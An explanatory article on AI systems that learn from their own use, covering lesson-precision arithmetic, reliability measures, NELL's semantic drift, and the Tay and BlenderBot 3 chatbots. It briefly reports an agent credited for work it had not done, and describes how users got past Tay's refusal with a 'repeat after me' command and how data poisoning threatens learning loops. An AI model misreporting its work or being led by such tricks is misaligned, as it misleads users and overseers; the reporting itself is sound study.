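# Whether AI systems can learn from their own use, and what that does to their reliability

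## What it means for an AI system to learn from its own use

An AI system learns from its own use when records of its operation lastingly change how it behaves afterwards. The records can be conversations, ratings, corrections, purchases, test results, or notes that the system wrote during a task. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude get most of their ability from a very large body of text that developers gathered before anyone used the product. Researchers who study how a system might keep learning after that point usually call the subject continual learning. They ask whether use can add to what a system can do, and whether learning this way makes the system more or less dependable. A system could plausibly get better at its work on average while becoming harder to rely on.

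### Pretraining and the knowledge cutoff

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections that each carry a number, called a weight. The weights start out random. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts them by repeating one exercise an enormous number of times. Software splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives the model the tokens up to some point, and compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that comes next in the text. The penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; at 0.9, it would be about 0.11. The training program then works out which way to change each weight to lower the loss, and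 moves it slightly that way.

This procedure produces a set of numbers, the weights, that make "Paris" likely in that place and in similar ones, rather than storing the sentence itself. Facts, grammar, arithmetic and programming all help with prediction, so the weights come to encode a good deal of each. Developers then turn the text predictor into an assistant through shorter stages called post-training. Anthropic says its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 was pretrained on a mix of web text, public and private datasets and machine-written data, and then went through substantial post-training.

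A model has a knowledge cutoff because developers have to stop collecting text before they can train, test and release it, so the weights contain nothing about later events. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff of Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, so the model was about five months out of date at release. A newer model need not have newer knowledge. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the same June cutoff for the version released on 1 September. Several earlier models also shared a cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A cutoff is also less sharp than a single date suggests, because people go on writing about an event for years, so the training data covers the last months before the cutoff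 thinly.

### What a conversation changes

To answer a user, the system runs the conversation so far through its weights to get probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. This process doesn't change the weights. Changing them would take a separate training run, which computes a loss and an adjustment for each weight, and nobody normally does one after release. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, notes that telling a model it did a good job has no effect on its weights.

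The model does adapt within a conversation. A user can explain that a firm writes its dates day first, or show three examples of an invoice format, and later answers will follow suit. Researchers call this in-context learning, and Transformer dates its first demonstration to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. The input can now hold many instructions and examples (up to a million tokens for current Claude models). They work only while they stay in the input, and a new conversation starts from the same weights without them.

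When a product such as ChatGPT recalls a user's name, software adds a stored line of text to the model's input. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* stresses that the model's weights do not change. But its behaviour does, and that change outlasts the conversation, so a definition of learning based only on weights would exclude it.

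*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, has a notation that keeps the possibilities apart. Let θ stand for the weights, s for whatever store the system keeps outside them, and e for new experience. An update rule U takes all three and returns new weights and a new store. For a model with frozen weights it reduces to

U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′)

where only the store changes. In an ordinary conversation without a memory feature both θ and s come out as they went in, and that is the line between adaptation and lasting learning.

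### Four routes from use to later behaviour

The slowest way for an AI system to learn from its own use is periodic retraining on logs. A developer keeps records of use, selects some of them and mixes them into the training data of the next model. Anthropic says it trains on user inputs and outputs in three cases: when people submit them as feedback, when it flags them as violations of its usage policy, and when users have opted in. Users see the effect weeks or months later, in a new release. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, a 2026 essay, says that developers usually train a new base model about once a year, with post-training every few weeks in between, and does not count this as continual learning. That seems too strict for the present purpose, because if a complaint in March alters an answer in June, use has changed the system's behaviour.

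Frequent weight updates shorten the delay to days or hours. With low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, developers freeze the original network and train only a small set of added weights, which takes little enough computation to repeat every night. The obstacles mostly concern whether developers can trust the updates. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* says that before a company lets a deployed model alter itself routinely, it must manage data quality, privacy, the loss of old skills and deliberate poisoning, and be able to undo a bad update.

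A system can also save notes to an external memory (a folder of files or a database). During later tasks, software searches this memory and adds relevant passages to the model's input, while the model's weights stay fixed. Anthropic tested this with the card game Slay the Spire by giving Claude Fable 5 files that persisted between attempts. The files improved its play three times as much as they improved the older Opus 4.8's, so the value of notes depends on the model using them. Gradient Flow considers changes of this kind cheap, inspectable and reversible, and expects many teams to adopt them without calling them continual learning.

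The remaining route does not require anyone to make a decision. A deployed system changes the world, which then supplies the next round of data. People publish text that a model wrote, and a crawler collects it for the next corpus. If a medical warning leads to successful treatment, the patient's record shows a good outcome instead of the predicted bad one. The notation above has no symbol for this effect, because the system changes e, its own future experience, rather than θ or s. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes a small-scale version in software agents (models that carry out tasks step by step), where whatever an agent leaves behind in a web application becomes part of its next task.

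Three of these routes apply to Claude as of late 2026. Anthropic states that the training mix of Sonnet 5.5 may include feedback, bug reports and chats that users have released for training, so periodic retraining is at least a possible route. Anthropic also tests and advertises a notes feature. The third route is altered data. According to Anthropic's public summary of the training content of Claude Opus 5 (2026), the company's crawlers gathered web pages from March 2024 to July 2026. Chatbots were widely used throughout that period, so the pages presumably include a fair amount of chatbot-written text.

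Frequent weight updates are rare. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, wrote early in 2026 that developers had not yet made learning after release robust enough for leading models, and *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* found nobody shipping true online updates from user data at scale. Cursor, which makes programming tools, comes close by retraining its coding models within hours. Nothing seems to have changed for the strongest general models by November, when the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that he saw no meaningful difference between Anthropic's training summary for the new models and its earlier ones.

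### What to ask of any system that learns from use

Gradient Flow counts more than twenty startups built around some version of this loop. Its working definition covers them: a deployed system captures its own experience, turns it into a durable improvement, checks that the improvement breaks nothing else, and carries it forward. This is a good description of what companies hope to sell, but it assumes success, and a system that changes lastingly for the worse has also learned from use. The definition is more useful as a set of questions about what the system records, who judges which records become lessons, where the lessons are stored, and what anyone tests before they take effect.

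A system can learn only from what the record of its use contains. A log that holds only a thumbs-up doesn't include whether the user checked the answer, and a transcript of a customer call may leave out whether the refund ever arrived. The judgment of whether a use succeeded can come from a true outcome (the program compiles, the patient recovers), a user, another model, or the system itself. These sources differ greatly in how often they count a failure as a success, and they also differ in availability. The true outcome is the best of them, but it is very often missing.

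Where an AI system stores what it learns affects how easily people can find and remove an error. People can read a notes file and delete a false sentence. The same error in the model's weights is spread across many numbers that also affect its other behavior, so the practical remedy is to restore an earlier version and lose whatever else the model has learned since. Developers routinely test new models before release, but this is awkward for a model that changes daily. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer hold for a model that keeps learning, according to Transformer.

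### Lesson precision

A judge's quality has a consequence that is easy to underrate, and a little arithmetic brings it out. Suppose that a share p of a system's attempts succeed. The judge accepts a share t of the successes and, by mistake, a share f of the failures. Out of all attempts, then, pt are accepted successes and (1 − p)f are accepted failures. The share of accepted lessons that come from real successes is the lesson precision:

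precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

A reasonably good judge might accept 90% of successful attempts (t = 0.9) and 20% of failed ones (f = 0.2). If 30 of 100 attempts succeed, it accepts 27 successes and 14 failures, so 27 of the 41 lessons (about 66%) are sound. If a weaker system succeeds only 10 times in 100, the same judge accepts 9 successes and 18 failures. Precision drops to 33%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

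| Share of attempts that succeed (p) | Precision at f = 0.20 | Precision at f = 0.05 | Precision at f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 89% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 67% | 91% |

(All with t = 0.9.)

The odds that an accepted lesson is sound equal the odds that an attempt succeeds, p / (1 − p), multiplied by t / f. The judge above multiplies the odds by 4.5, whatever the system's success rate. If the system succeeds less than about 18% of the time, an accepted lesson is still more likely to be unsound than sound. Once t is near 0.9, raising it further so that the judge misses fewer good attempts does little for precision, while halving f doubles the odds.

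Using a judge to filter lessons can be worse than accepting them all. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a small model judged simulated customer-service conversations by the customer's closing reaction. On retail tasks it approved 50% of the successes and 6% of the failures, so approval multiplied the odds of success by about eight. On airline tasks it approved 6% of the successes and 30% of the failures, because customers who could not see the booking database thanked the agent for work it had not done. There t / f is 0.2, so at a success rate of 25%, about one approved lesson in sixteen would be sound, compared with one in four if the judge accepted everything.

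The formula doesn't show how much harm bad lessons do, which must depend on the task and the learner. There is some reason to fear that the harm compounds. If training on failures lowers p, precision falls in the next round even with the same judge, and p may fall again. Kongsilp found a pattern consistent with this in 97 two-week runs of a small model that learned each night from the day's accepted attempts. The share of failures among a run's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orderings. Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures for the judge to accept. The correlation was −0.61 without the runs in which the true outcome served as judge.

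The formula also treats t and f as fixed for simplicity. When a system judges its own attempts, every update changes the judge as well as the learner. As the learner improves, its remaining failures may well be the plausible ones, which are harder to catch, so f could rise as p rises.

### Measures of reliability

AI systems are usually scored on single-try success, the share of tasks they complete on one attempt. This measures ability fairly well but is a poor measure of dependability. A company that uses a system to process the same kind of claim every day cares whether it works every time, so success in all k tries is a better measure for that purpose. If each try is independent and has an 80% chance of success, the chance of succeeding in all four of four tries is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, while the chance of succeeding at least once is about 99.8%.

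Tries are seldom independent in that way, which is why the stricter measure is informative. One system might complete every task with probability 0.8, while another always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20. Both score 80% on a single try. When all four tries must succeed, the first system's score falls to 41% and the second's stays at 80%. Users of the second system can also learn which tasks not to give it.

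Neither measure compares a system with its own past, so learning from use requires a third measure: the share of previously completed tasks that the system fails after an update. Suppose a system completes 70 of 100 test tasks before an update and 75 after it. The average has risen, but the update may have added 15 successes and destroyed 10, so that one in seven of the tasks people relied on no longer works. Chance alone can also produce apparent losses. If a system has an 80% chance of completing each task, it will fail about a fifth of its earlier successes on a single retest, even without an update. A fair test therefore repeats each task several times before and after the update, and subtracts the losses that would occur without an update.

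Researchers in continual learning often report a related quantity, backward transfer. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* defines it for a model that learns a series of tasks as the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks, from just after the model learns each one to the end of the series. A negative value means that later learning damaged earlier skill. Because backward transfer is an average, gains on one task can hide losses on another. The paper's experiments also show that such damage can occur even when the weights are fixed. GEPA, a method that rewrites a model's instructions without changing its weights, improved results on financial questions by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain after it went on to rewrite the instructions for biology.

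### Whether models need to learn after release

People who build and follow these systems disagree about how much this matters for the future of AI. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" for language models, and a bottleneck to general intelligence that would last more than a few years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him some months later, as Transformer recounts. Patel argues that human employees are valuable less for what they know on the first day than for what they learn from six months of corrections.

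Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, goes further and considers a separate training phase odd. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. In autumn 2026 he and Javed, his former student, presented Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Their view rests on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every model of it is an approximation and must be revised for as long as it is in use. If that is right, training on a larger corpus would only delay the need for revision.

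On the other side, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks that developers need only "keep scaling systems" to arrive at something indistinguishable from human learning. Mowshowitz claimed more modestly that language models would transform the world even if they never acquired the ability to learn continually. *When Memories Get Good*, a 2026 essay, expects better notes and better use of long inputs to make an unglamorous kind of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027, with no theoretical breakthrough. Dario Amodei and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic are often grouped with this side. Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem might be less difficult than it seems, and Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. But these are forecasts that the ability will come soon, and they do not imply that models can do without it. Writers disagree about which side the former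 OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy is on.

Regular retraining costs less than critics sometimes assume. Instead of starting from nothing each time, developers can continue pretraining on new text mixed with a small fraction of the old. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* cites experiments in which this matched full retraining for models of up to 10 billion parameters (weights). Mowshowitz's claim has also held up well. Anthropic reports that during testing before its release, Claude Fable 5.2, whose weights were frozen, helped to solve two open problems in the physics of black holes and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

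Patel's worry, though, is about the gradual accumulation of experience in one particular job, where the results are less favorable to the optimists' view. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on sequences of expert-checked tasks, using a measure of gain meant to separate what a system learned along the way from what it could already do. Keeping past experience in the input worked better than using systems built to manage memory, which supports the case for long inputs. But the agents often overfitted to what they had just observed, or failed to apply information from earlier tasks to later ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight ways of updating a model and concluded that methods relying on written instructions alone fell short in most of its settings. Its test model had only 8 billion parameters, and a stronger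 one might make better use of the same notes, as Fable 5 did at Slay the Spire.

What a system needs depends largely on whether the knowledge for a job can be written down. If it can, a notes file and a long input may be enough. Gradient Flow argues that some expertise can't be, because it consists of repeated examples, corrections and small judgments that an experienced employee could never fully put into a prompt. It speculates that regular weight updates will take hold first in high-volume, valuable work where the feedback is clear.

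## NELL, the program that read the web and learned from its own beliefs

The Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, was a program at Carnegie Mellon University that collected facts from web pages around the clock and trained itself on those facts. Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, led the project. NELL started on 12 January 2010, according to Mitchell's slides *Never Ending Language Learning*, and ended in September 2018, according to *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell and Talukdar, 2019). Researchers had already designed similarly ambitious learning programs, but Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues knew of none that had learned continuously for long (*Never-Ending Learning*, 2018).

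NELL stored what it learned in a database that anyone could browse and download. The researchers called each fact it accepted a belief, such as "anger is an emotion." NELL had no customer reactions to learn from, so the record of its own operation was mainly this list of beliefs. Each day, it used the previous day's output as training examples.

Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, required the program to extract new facts each day and to get better at extracting them, so that it could go back to the previous day's pages and find more facts with fewer mistakes. They hoped to exploit the web's redundancy. Many facts appear on many pages in different words, so a program that recognises a fact in one wording can use that fact to learn other wordings.

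### One cycle of reading and retraining

People first wrote an ontology, a list of the kinds of things and relations that NELL should look for. The 2010 version had 123 categories, such as city and baked good, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport. Each came with 10 to 15 true examples, called seeds. NELL worked from two billion sentences taken from 500 million English web pages, and it could also query a search engine.

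Four extractors then proposed candidate facts:

- The pattern learner looked for wordings that often surround known examples. Known cities turn up after "mayor of", so any other phrase found there became a candidate city. Its confidence in a candidate was 1 − 0.5^c, where c is the number of learned patterns that picked the candidate out. One pattern gives 50%, two give 75% and four give about 94%.
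- The page extractor searched for pages that listed several known examples together, and took the remaining items from the same list or table.
- The word-form classifier looked only at the phrase itself. A phrase whose last word is "peak" is probably a mountain.
- The rule learner looked for regularities among existing beliefs, for example that an athlete in the NBA plays basketball (with probability 0.95).

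Another component, the Knowledge Integrator, promoted a candidate to a belief if one extractor had more than 90% confidence in it, or if several extractors proposed it with lower confidence. A phrase proposed only by the pattern learner therefore needed four patterns to be accepted, but could be accepted with fewer if another extractor also proposed it. The extractors then retrained on the enlarged set of beliefs, treating them all as true, and the cycle began again. In 2010 a cycle took about a day.

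NELL judged its own beliefs, and its lesson precision was the share of them that were true. In the early version, the integrator never demoted a belief after promoting it, so the system could not remove false beliefs it had already accepted.

### How "Internet cookies" became a baked good

Researchers call the characteristic failure of such loops semantic drift. Mitchell's slides illustrate it with a program that has only a pattern learner. The program starts from cities such as Paris and Pittsburgh and learns the pattern "live in X". The pattern matches Berlin, but also "denial", from the phrase "live in denial". The program then learns "traits such as X" from "denial" and soon adds anxiety and selfishness to its list of cities.

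NELL made a mistake of this kind with baked goods. Carlson and colleagues traced one instance of it through the extractors:

1. NELL correctly believed that cookies are baked goods.
2. Web pages often mention that cookies "are enabled in" a browser, so the pattern learner adopted "X are enabled in" as a sign of a baked good.
3. The pattern picked out "persistent cookies", a kind of file that websites store on a visitor's computer, as a candidate.
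4. The word-form classifier had learned from edible cookies that phrases ending in "cookies" name baked goods, so it gave the candidate a high probability.
5. Two extractors now supported "persistent cookies", and the integrator promoted it.

A New York Times article, excerpted in Moral Machines' *Machine Learning Project at Carnegie Mellon* (2010), described how one false belief led NELL to others. NELL had classified "Internet cookies" as a baked good and had read the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies". When it then read "I deleted my files", it inferred that files were probably baked goods too. "It started this whole avalanche of mistakes," Mitchell told the newspaper.

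A word with two meanings was enough to start this error, without any earlier false belief. By the time the error reached "files", which has no word in common with "cookies", it no longer depended on the ambiguity. A real baked good mostly appears in wordings that NELL has already learned, about ovens and recipes, whereas a false member brings in wordings from its own subject, and the web has a great deal of text about computers. That is probably why one false belief could lead to so many others.

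### Precision over the first 67 days

NELL completed 66 cycles in its first 67 days and accepted 242,453 beliefs, 95% of them about category membership. Carlson and colleagues divided the run into three periods, drew 100 new beliefs at random from each and had people check them. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Cycles | New beliefs | Estimated precision | Implied false beliefs |
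|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 32,700 |

Each estimate comes from a sample of 100, so it could be off by up to about ten points, which is much less than the overall fall. Accuracy averaged 74% over the whole run, so after two months the database held roughly 64,000 false beliefs, all available as training examples.

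Carlson and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. The easiest facts come first, so later cycles need better extractors just to maintain the same precision. NELL also made mistakes that led it to learn further mistakes. The two causes are hard to separate, but the figures for seven randomly chosen categories are suggestive. Six, including cities and record labels, still had a precision between 80% and 100% in the last period. Precision for card games fell from 40% to 20% to 0%. Casino spam had led NELL to accept phrases like "deposit casino bonuses free online list", and retraining on them presumably lowered precision further.

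Card games, one of the seven categories, supplied 6% of the new beliefs in the first period and 38% in the last. Their share could grow because NELL would eventually run out of real record labels to add, but not of false card games. Weighting each category by its number of new beliefs gives a precision of about 58% in the last period, or about 94% without card games. Seven categories are too few to settle the matter for all 123, but these results are consistent with most of NELL working well while a few categories accumulated more and more errors.

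### The defences and where they leaked

NELL's designers expected drift and relied mainly on agreement between extractors to limit it. If two extractors are each wrong about 10% of candidates, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same candidate only 1% of the time. About 57% of the beliefs from the first 67 days had support from more than one extractor. But the assumption of independence was weak, because all the extractors trained on the same beliefs. In the cookie case, the same word misled both the pattern learner and the word-form classifier, even though they used different evidence.

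The ontology also recorded which categories exclude each other. A beverage can't be a city, so known beverages served as negative examples when NELL learned to identify cities, and the integrator did not promote a candidate that already belonged to an excluded category. If NELL had had a category of emotions that contained "denial", the integrator would have kept "denial" out of the cities. This works only if somebody has defined the other category and NELL has already filled it. According to the New York Times, NELL apparently had too little information about baked goods or the Internet to correct the cookie error.

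The integrator checked the types of the phrases in a relation. For a belief about which country a city is in, for example, it checked that one phrase could be a city and the other a country. The early check was lenient because a phrase only had to be a candidate for the right category. Carlson and colleagues include Dublin Airport as a city in Ireland among their printed examples of promoted beliefs.

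Human review was the remaining defence against errors. During the first 67 days, people only approved or rejected the rule learner's proposals, which took a few minutes per batch. By mid-2010 the team had noticed that about a quarter of the categories and relations were much less accurate than the rest. From June, the researchers scanned each of the 178 categories and relations for about five minutes every two weeks and corrected blatant errors. That comes to about 15 hours every two weeks, several times the 10 to 15 minutes a day that Carlson and colleagues had planned.

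The corrections seem to have helped. Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL* had nearly 440,000 beliefs by October. Evans's *A computer learns the hard way*, an interview from around that time, puts the program's accuracy at 87%, well above the 74% of the first two months, but does not explain how the 87% was measured. Mitchell's ideal was a system that needed no human help, but he told the New York Times, "We're not there yet."

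### What kept improving and what did not

Mitchell and colleagues report that by July 2017, NELL had completed 1,064 cycles and held about 117 million beliefs. It had high confidence in only 3.81 million of these, or about 3%. The later program could delete beliefs it had lost confidence in, which fixed one of the worst flaws of the 2010 version.

NELL's reading improved between 2010 and 2016, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (2017), the project's final report to the US Air Force. The researchers retrained the program on each of twelve snapshots of its database from that period, then had each resulting version rank its 1,000 most confident new predictions for 31 categories and relations. People judged about 11,000 of these predictions. Mean average precision, which is higher when correct predictions come nearer the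 top of the ranking and reaches 1 when the ranking is perfect, rose from 0.30 to 0.55.

NELL is good evidence that a system can build on its own output for years without collapsing, but weaker evidence that a system can improve by itself, because NELL had help. Over its first 802 cycles, people sent in 85,088 corrections, nearly all pointing out false beliefs, and the team added new extractors that used images, live web searches and other sources. The published results don't show how much NELL would have improved without this help.

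Precision also varied widely by subject. Among NELL's 1,000 most confident predictions, it was well above 95% for rivers, body parts and physiological conditions, and well below 50% for machine learning authors and for the capitals of countries. One of several explanations Mitchell and colleagues offer is that many of the false machine learning authors were computer scientists from other fields, and NELL had no category for those fields that could have supplied negative examples.

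Small categories caused a different problem. NELL found most of the world's countries in its first few hundred cycles but kept looking for more, because it had no way to detect that the category was full. It likewise added "counter earth" and "asteroid ida" to the planets. Its first emotions were common words like "gladness" and "loneliness", but by the end it was adding "incredible lightness" and "cavilingness". Some drift also remained. NELL strongly believed that phrases ending in "layer" were positions in a sports team, so it listed "cloud layer" alongside "quarterback" and had no easy way to detect the mistake.

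### Estimating errors without labels

All the automatic defences compare NELL's beliefs with one another. Mitchell and colleagues concede that an autonomous learner can at best detect whether its beliefs are consistent, and that consistent beliefs can still be false. However, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell showed in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* how to estimate the amount of error from the amount of agreement under some conditions.

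Suppose two classifiers answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase names a city. They have error rates e1 and e2, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability (1 − e1)(1 − e2), and also when both are wrong, which has probability e1·e2, because with only two possible answers two wrong answers must be the same. Adding these gives

agreement = 1 − e1 − e2 + 2·e1·e2

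Two classifiers have only one agreement rate, which isn't enough to find their two unknown error rates. Three classifiers form three pairs, so their agreement rates give three equations for the three unknown error rates. If the error rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time. Running the classifiers on unlabelled phrases is enough to measure these percentages.

To work backwards, write a for the agreement rate of a pair. The formula rearranges to

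2a − 1 = (1 − 2e1)(1 − 2e2)

so the three pairs give 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two values that involve classifier 1 and dividing by the value that doesn't gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which is (1 − 2e1)². The square root is 0.8, so e1 is 0.1, and the same steps recover 0.2 and 0.3 for the others. The method does have to assume that the classifiers are better than chance, because error rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would produce exactly the same agreement.

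When the classifiers' errors are correlated, the formula underestimates their error rates. For example, if three classifiers are each wrong on 20% of phrases and their errors are independent, any two will both be wrong on 4% of phrases. If any two are instead both wrong on 12%, each pair agrees on 84% of phrases, and the formula gives an error rate of about 9%, less than half the true rate. If all three always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every phrase and the estimated error rate would be zero.

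NELL's classifiers were far from independent, even though its designers had tried to make them so. Platanios and colleagues checked them on 15 categories with about 20,000 labelled phrases each, and their figures imply that pairs of classifiers were wrong together roughly nine times as often as independent ones would be. Estimates that assumed independence were off from the true error rates by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some were impossible values. The researchers got better results with a method that allows for dependence. Many combinations of individual and shared error rates fit the same observed agreement, so the method picks the one with the least dependence. With four classifiers, its estimates were off by 0.5 points on average and ranked the classifiers correctly in every category.

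Choosing the least dependence is still an assumption, though a milder one, and it is least safe when all the classifiers make the same mistakes. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up with the same main title, therefore also used the ontology's constraints. If classifiers assign one phrase to two mutually exclusive categories, at least one classifier must be wrong. NELL itself seems to have gained little from this work. In October 2017, less than a year before the program stopped, the Air Force report still described adding the error estimates to NELL as a plan.

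### The end of the project

Mitchell told Evans in 2010 that the team had "absolutely no intention of stopping it from running". NELL ran for more than eight years, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, hosts version 1115 of its beliefs. By 2018, Mitchell and colleagues had reported that embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network learns to represent words, improved NELL's extraction, and they thought embeddings could be used much more widely. Language models then replaced NELL's approach, because pretraining puts facts and reading skill into a single set of weights without a hand-made ontology, separate extractors or a database of beliefs. The loop that produced NELL's baked-goods errors can still recur whenever an agent writes notes and later treats them as true.

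## Tay and BlenderBot 3, chatbots that learned from the public

NELL learned mostly from its own beliefs, with corrections from people who generally wanted it to work. A chatbot that learns from the public also meets users who want it to fail. The best-known case is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut down about 16 hours later. There is little evidence that Tay learned anything from its users, though it is often cited as a program that learned bigotry from them. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers at Facebook, later Meta, produced better evidence by retraining chatbots on real conversations.

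### Tay's sixteen hours

Tay imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American woman. Microsoft called it an experiment in "conversational understanding" and hoped that people would enjoy chatting with it while helping the company's research. According to The Next Web, Microsoft built Tay mainly from public data that it had anonymised, cleaned and filtered, and added material by a staff that included improvisational comedians.

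Tay sent more than 95,000 tweets in its 16 hours, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). That is about 100 a minute, too many for staff to check one by one. A few hours after the release, somebody posted a link to Tay on the message board 4chan and urged others to flood the chatbot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Many used the command "repeat after me", which made Tay send back whatever the user typed next. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who asked directly for an antisemitic remark, was refused, and then got it with the command.

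Microsoft took Tay offline, deleted many of the tweets and, two days after the release, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). The company blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited "a vulnerability in Tay", and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. On 30 March it accidentally put Tay back online during testing, and soon had to remove it again. Tay's successor, Zo, refused to discuss politics or religion.

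### What Tay learned, if anything

Microsoft intended Tay to learn. "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets," the Microsoft researcher Kati London told BuzzFeed News before the release, and Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. But Microsoft did not publish how this worked. Users' tweets might have changed the model within minutes, been added to a store of possible replies, or been saved for a retraining that never happened.

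The "repeat after me" tweets are not evidence of learning, because the command would have produced the same output for Tay's first user. Other offensive tweets did not involve the command. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum takes this as a sign that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. It may have, but such a sentence could also have come from the public data that Tay started with. *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) describes getting an offensive reply about Taylor Swift on the day of the release with little provocation. Showing that users had taught Tay something would require asking it the same question before and after the abuse, and the published examples contain no such comparison.

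Some outside analysts rejected the claim that Tay learned from users. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* argues that Tay used ALICE, an old open-source library of hand-written chatbot rules, or something like it, and that poor testing had left the repeat rule in. This is an inference from Tay's behaviour, and even if it is right about the repeat rule, other parts of Tay may still have learned. The opposite claim, that abusive users skewed Tay's dataset, is no better supported. It is stated as fact in an entry from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which PromptRiskDB reproduces. The only source listed in an earlier version of the entry, copied by Hack Liberty, is Microsoft's apology, which does not contain this claim.

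### A chatbot that asked what it should have said

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes the mechanism of a "self-feeding" chatbot, which chose its replies from about 128,000 messages that people had written. At each turn, a separate network estimated the user's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the conversation so far, including the user's latest message.

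- If the estimate was above 0.5, the software saved the user's message as an example of what a person would say at that point, and the chat continued.
- If it was below 0.5, the chatbot apologised and asked, "What should I have said instead?" The software saved the answer, and the chatbot later trained on predicting answers of this kind.

The researchers then retrained the chatbot on the saved examples and tested whether it could pick a person's actual reply from 20 candidates. A version that had started with 20,000 examples of human conversation improved from 30.3% to 39.7% when they added 60,000 examples of each new kind. A version that had started with 131,000 improved only from 44.7% to 46.3%, so learning from use helped more when ordinary training data was scarce. Adding 20,000 answers to the chatbot's question helped about as much as adding 60,000 messages from satisfied users, probably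 because each answer addressed a mistake the chatbot had just made.

The user's reaction was a much better sign of a poor reply than the chatbot's own confidence. After training on only 1,000 rated examples, the satisfaction network caught 84% of the poor replies, and 84% of the replies it flagged were poor. Flagging replies by the chatbot's uncertainty instead could catch nearly all the poor ones, but only 39% of the flagged replies were poor. A chatbot can also be uncertain because several replies would be acceptable.

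None of the saved examples trained the chatbot to imitate its own replies. When Hancock and colleagues trained the smaller version to do so, its accuracy fell from 30.3% to 19.3%. Keeping only the replies with a high satisfaction estimate raised accuracy only to 22.7%.

All the users were crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online. Some were careless or misunderstood the task, and the researchers did not clean the data, but the workers had little reason to sabotage a chatbot.

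### BlenderBot 3 and its users

In August 2022 Meta opened a much larger chatbot, BlenderBot 3, to adults in the United States on a public website. The paper *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down they could choose a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude", and the chatbot might ask what it could have done better. Meta also kept the conversations unless users opted out. The model did not learn during a chat, because the team planned to retrain it in large batches.

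Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if an automatic safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold they admit is fairly arbitrary. About 26% of conversations exceeded it. Crowdworkers judged 45% of users' messages good in the adversarial conversations, compared with 75% in the others. Publicity seems to have attracted much of the hostility. Before the launch, Meta had recruited users with a small advertising campaign, and far fewer of them were hostile.

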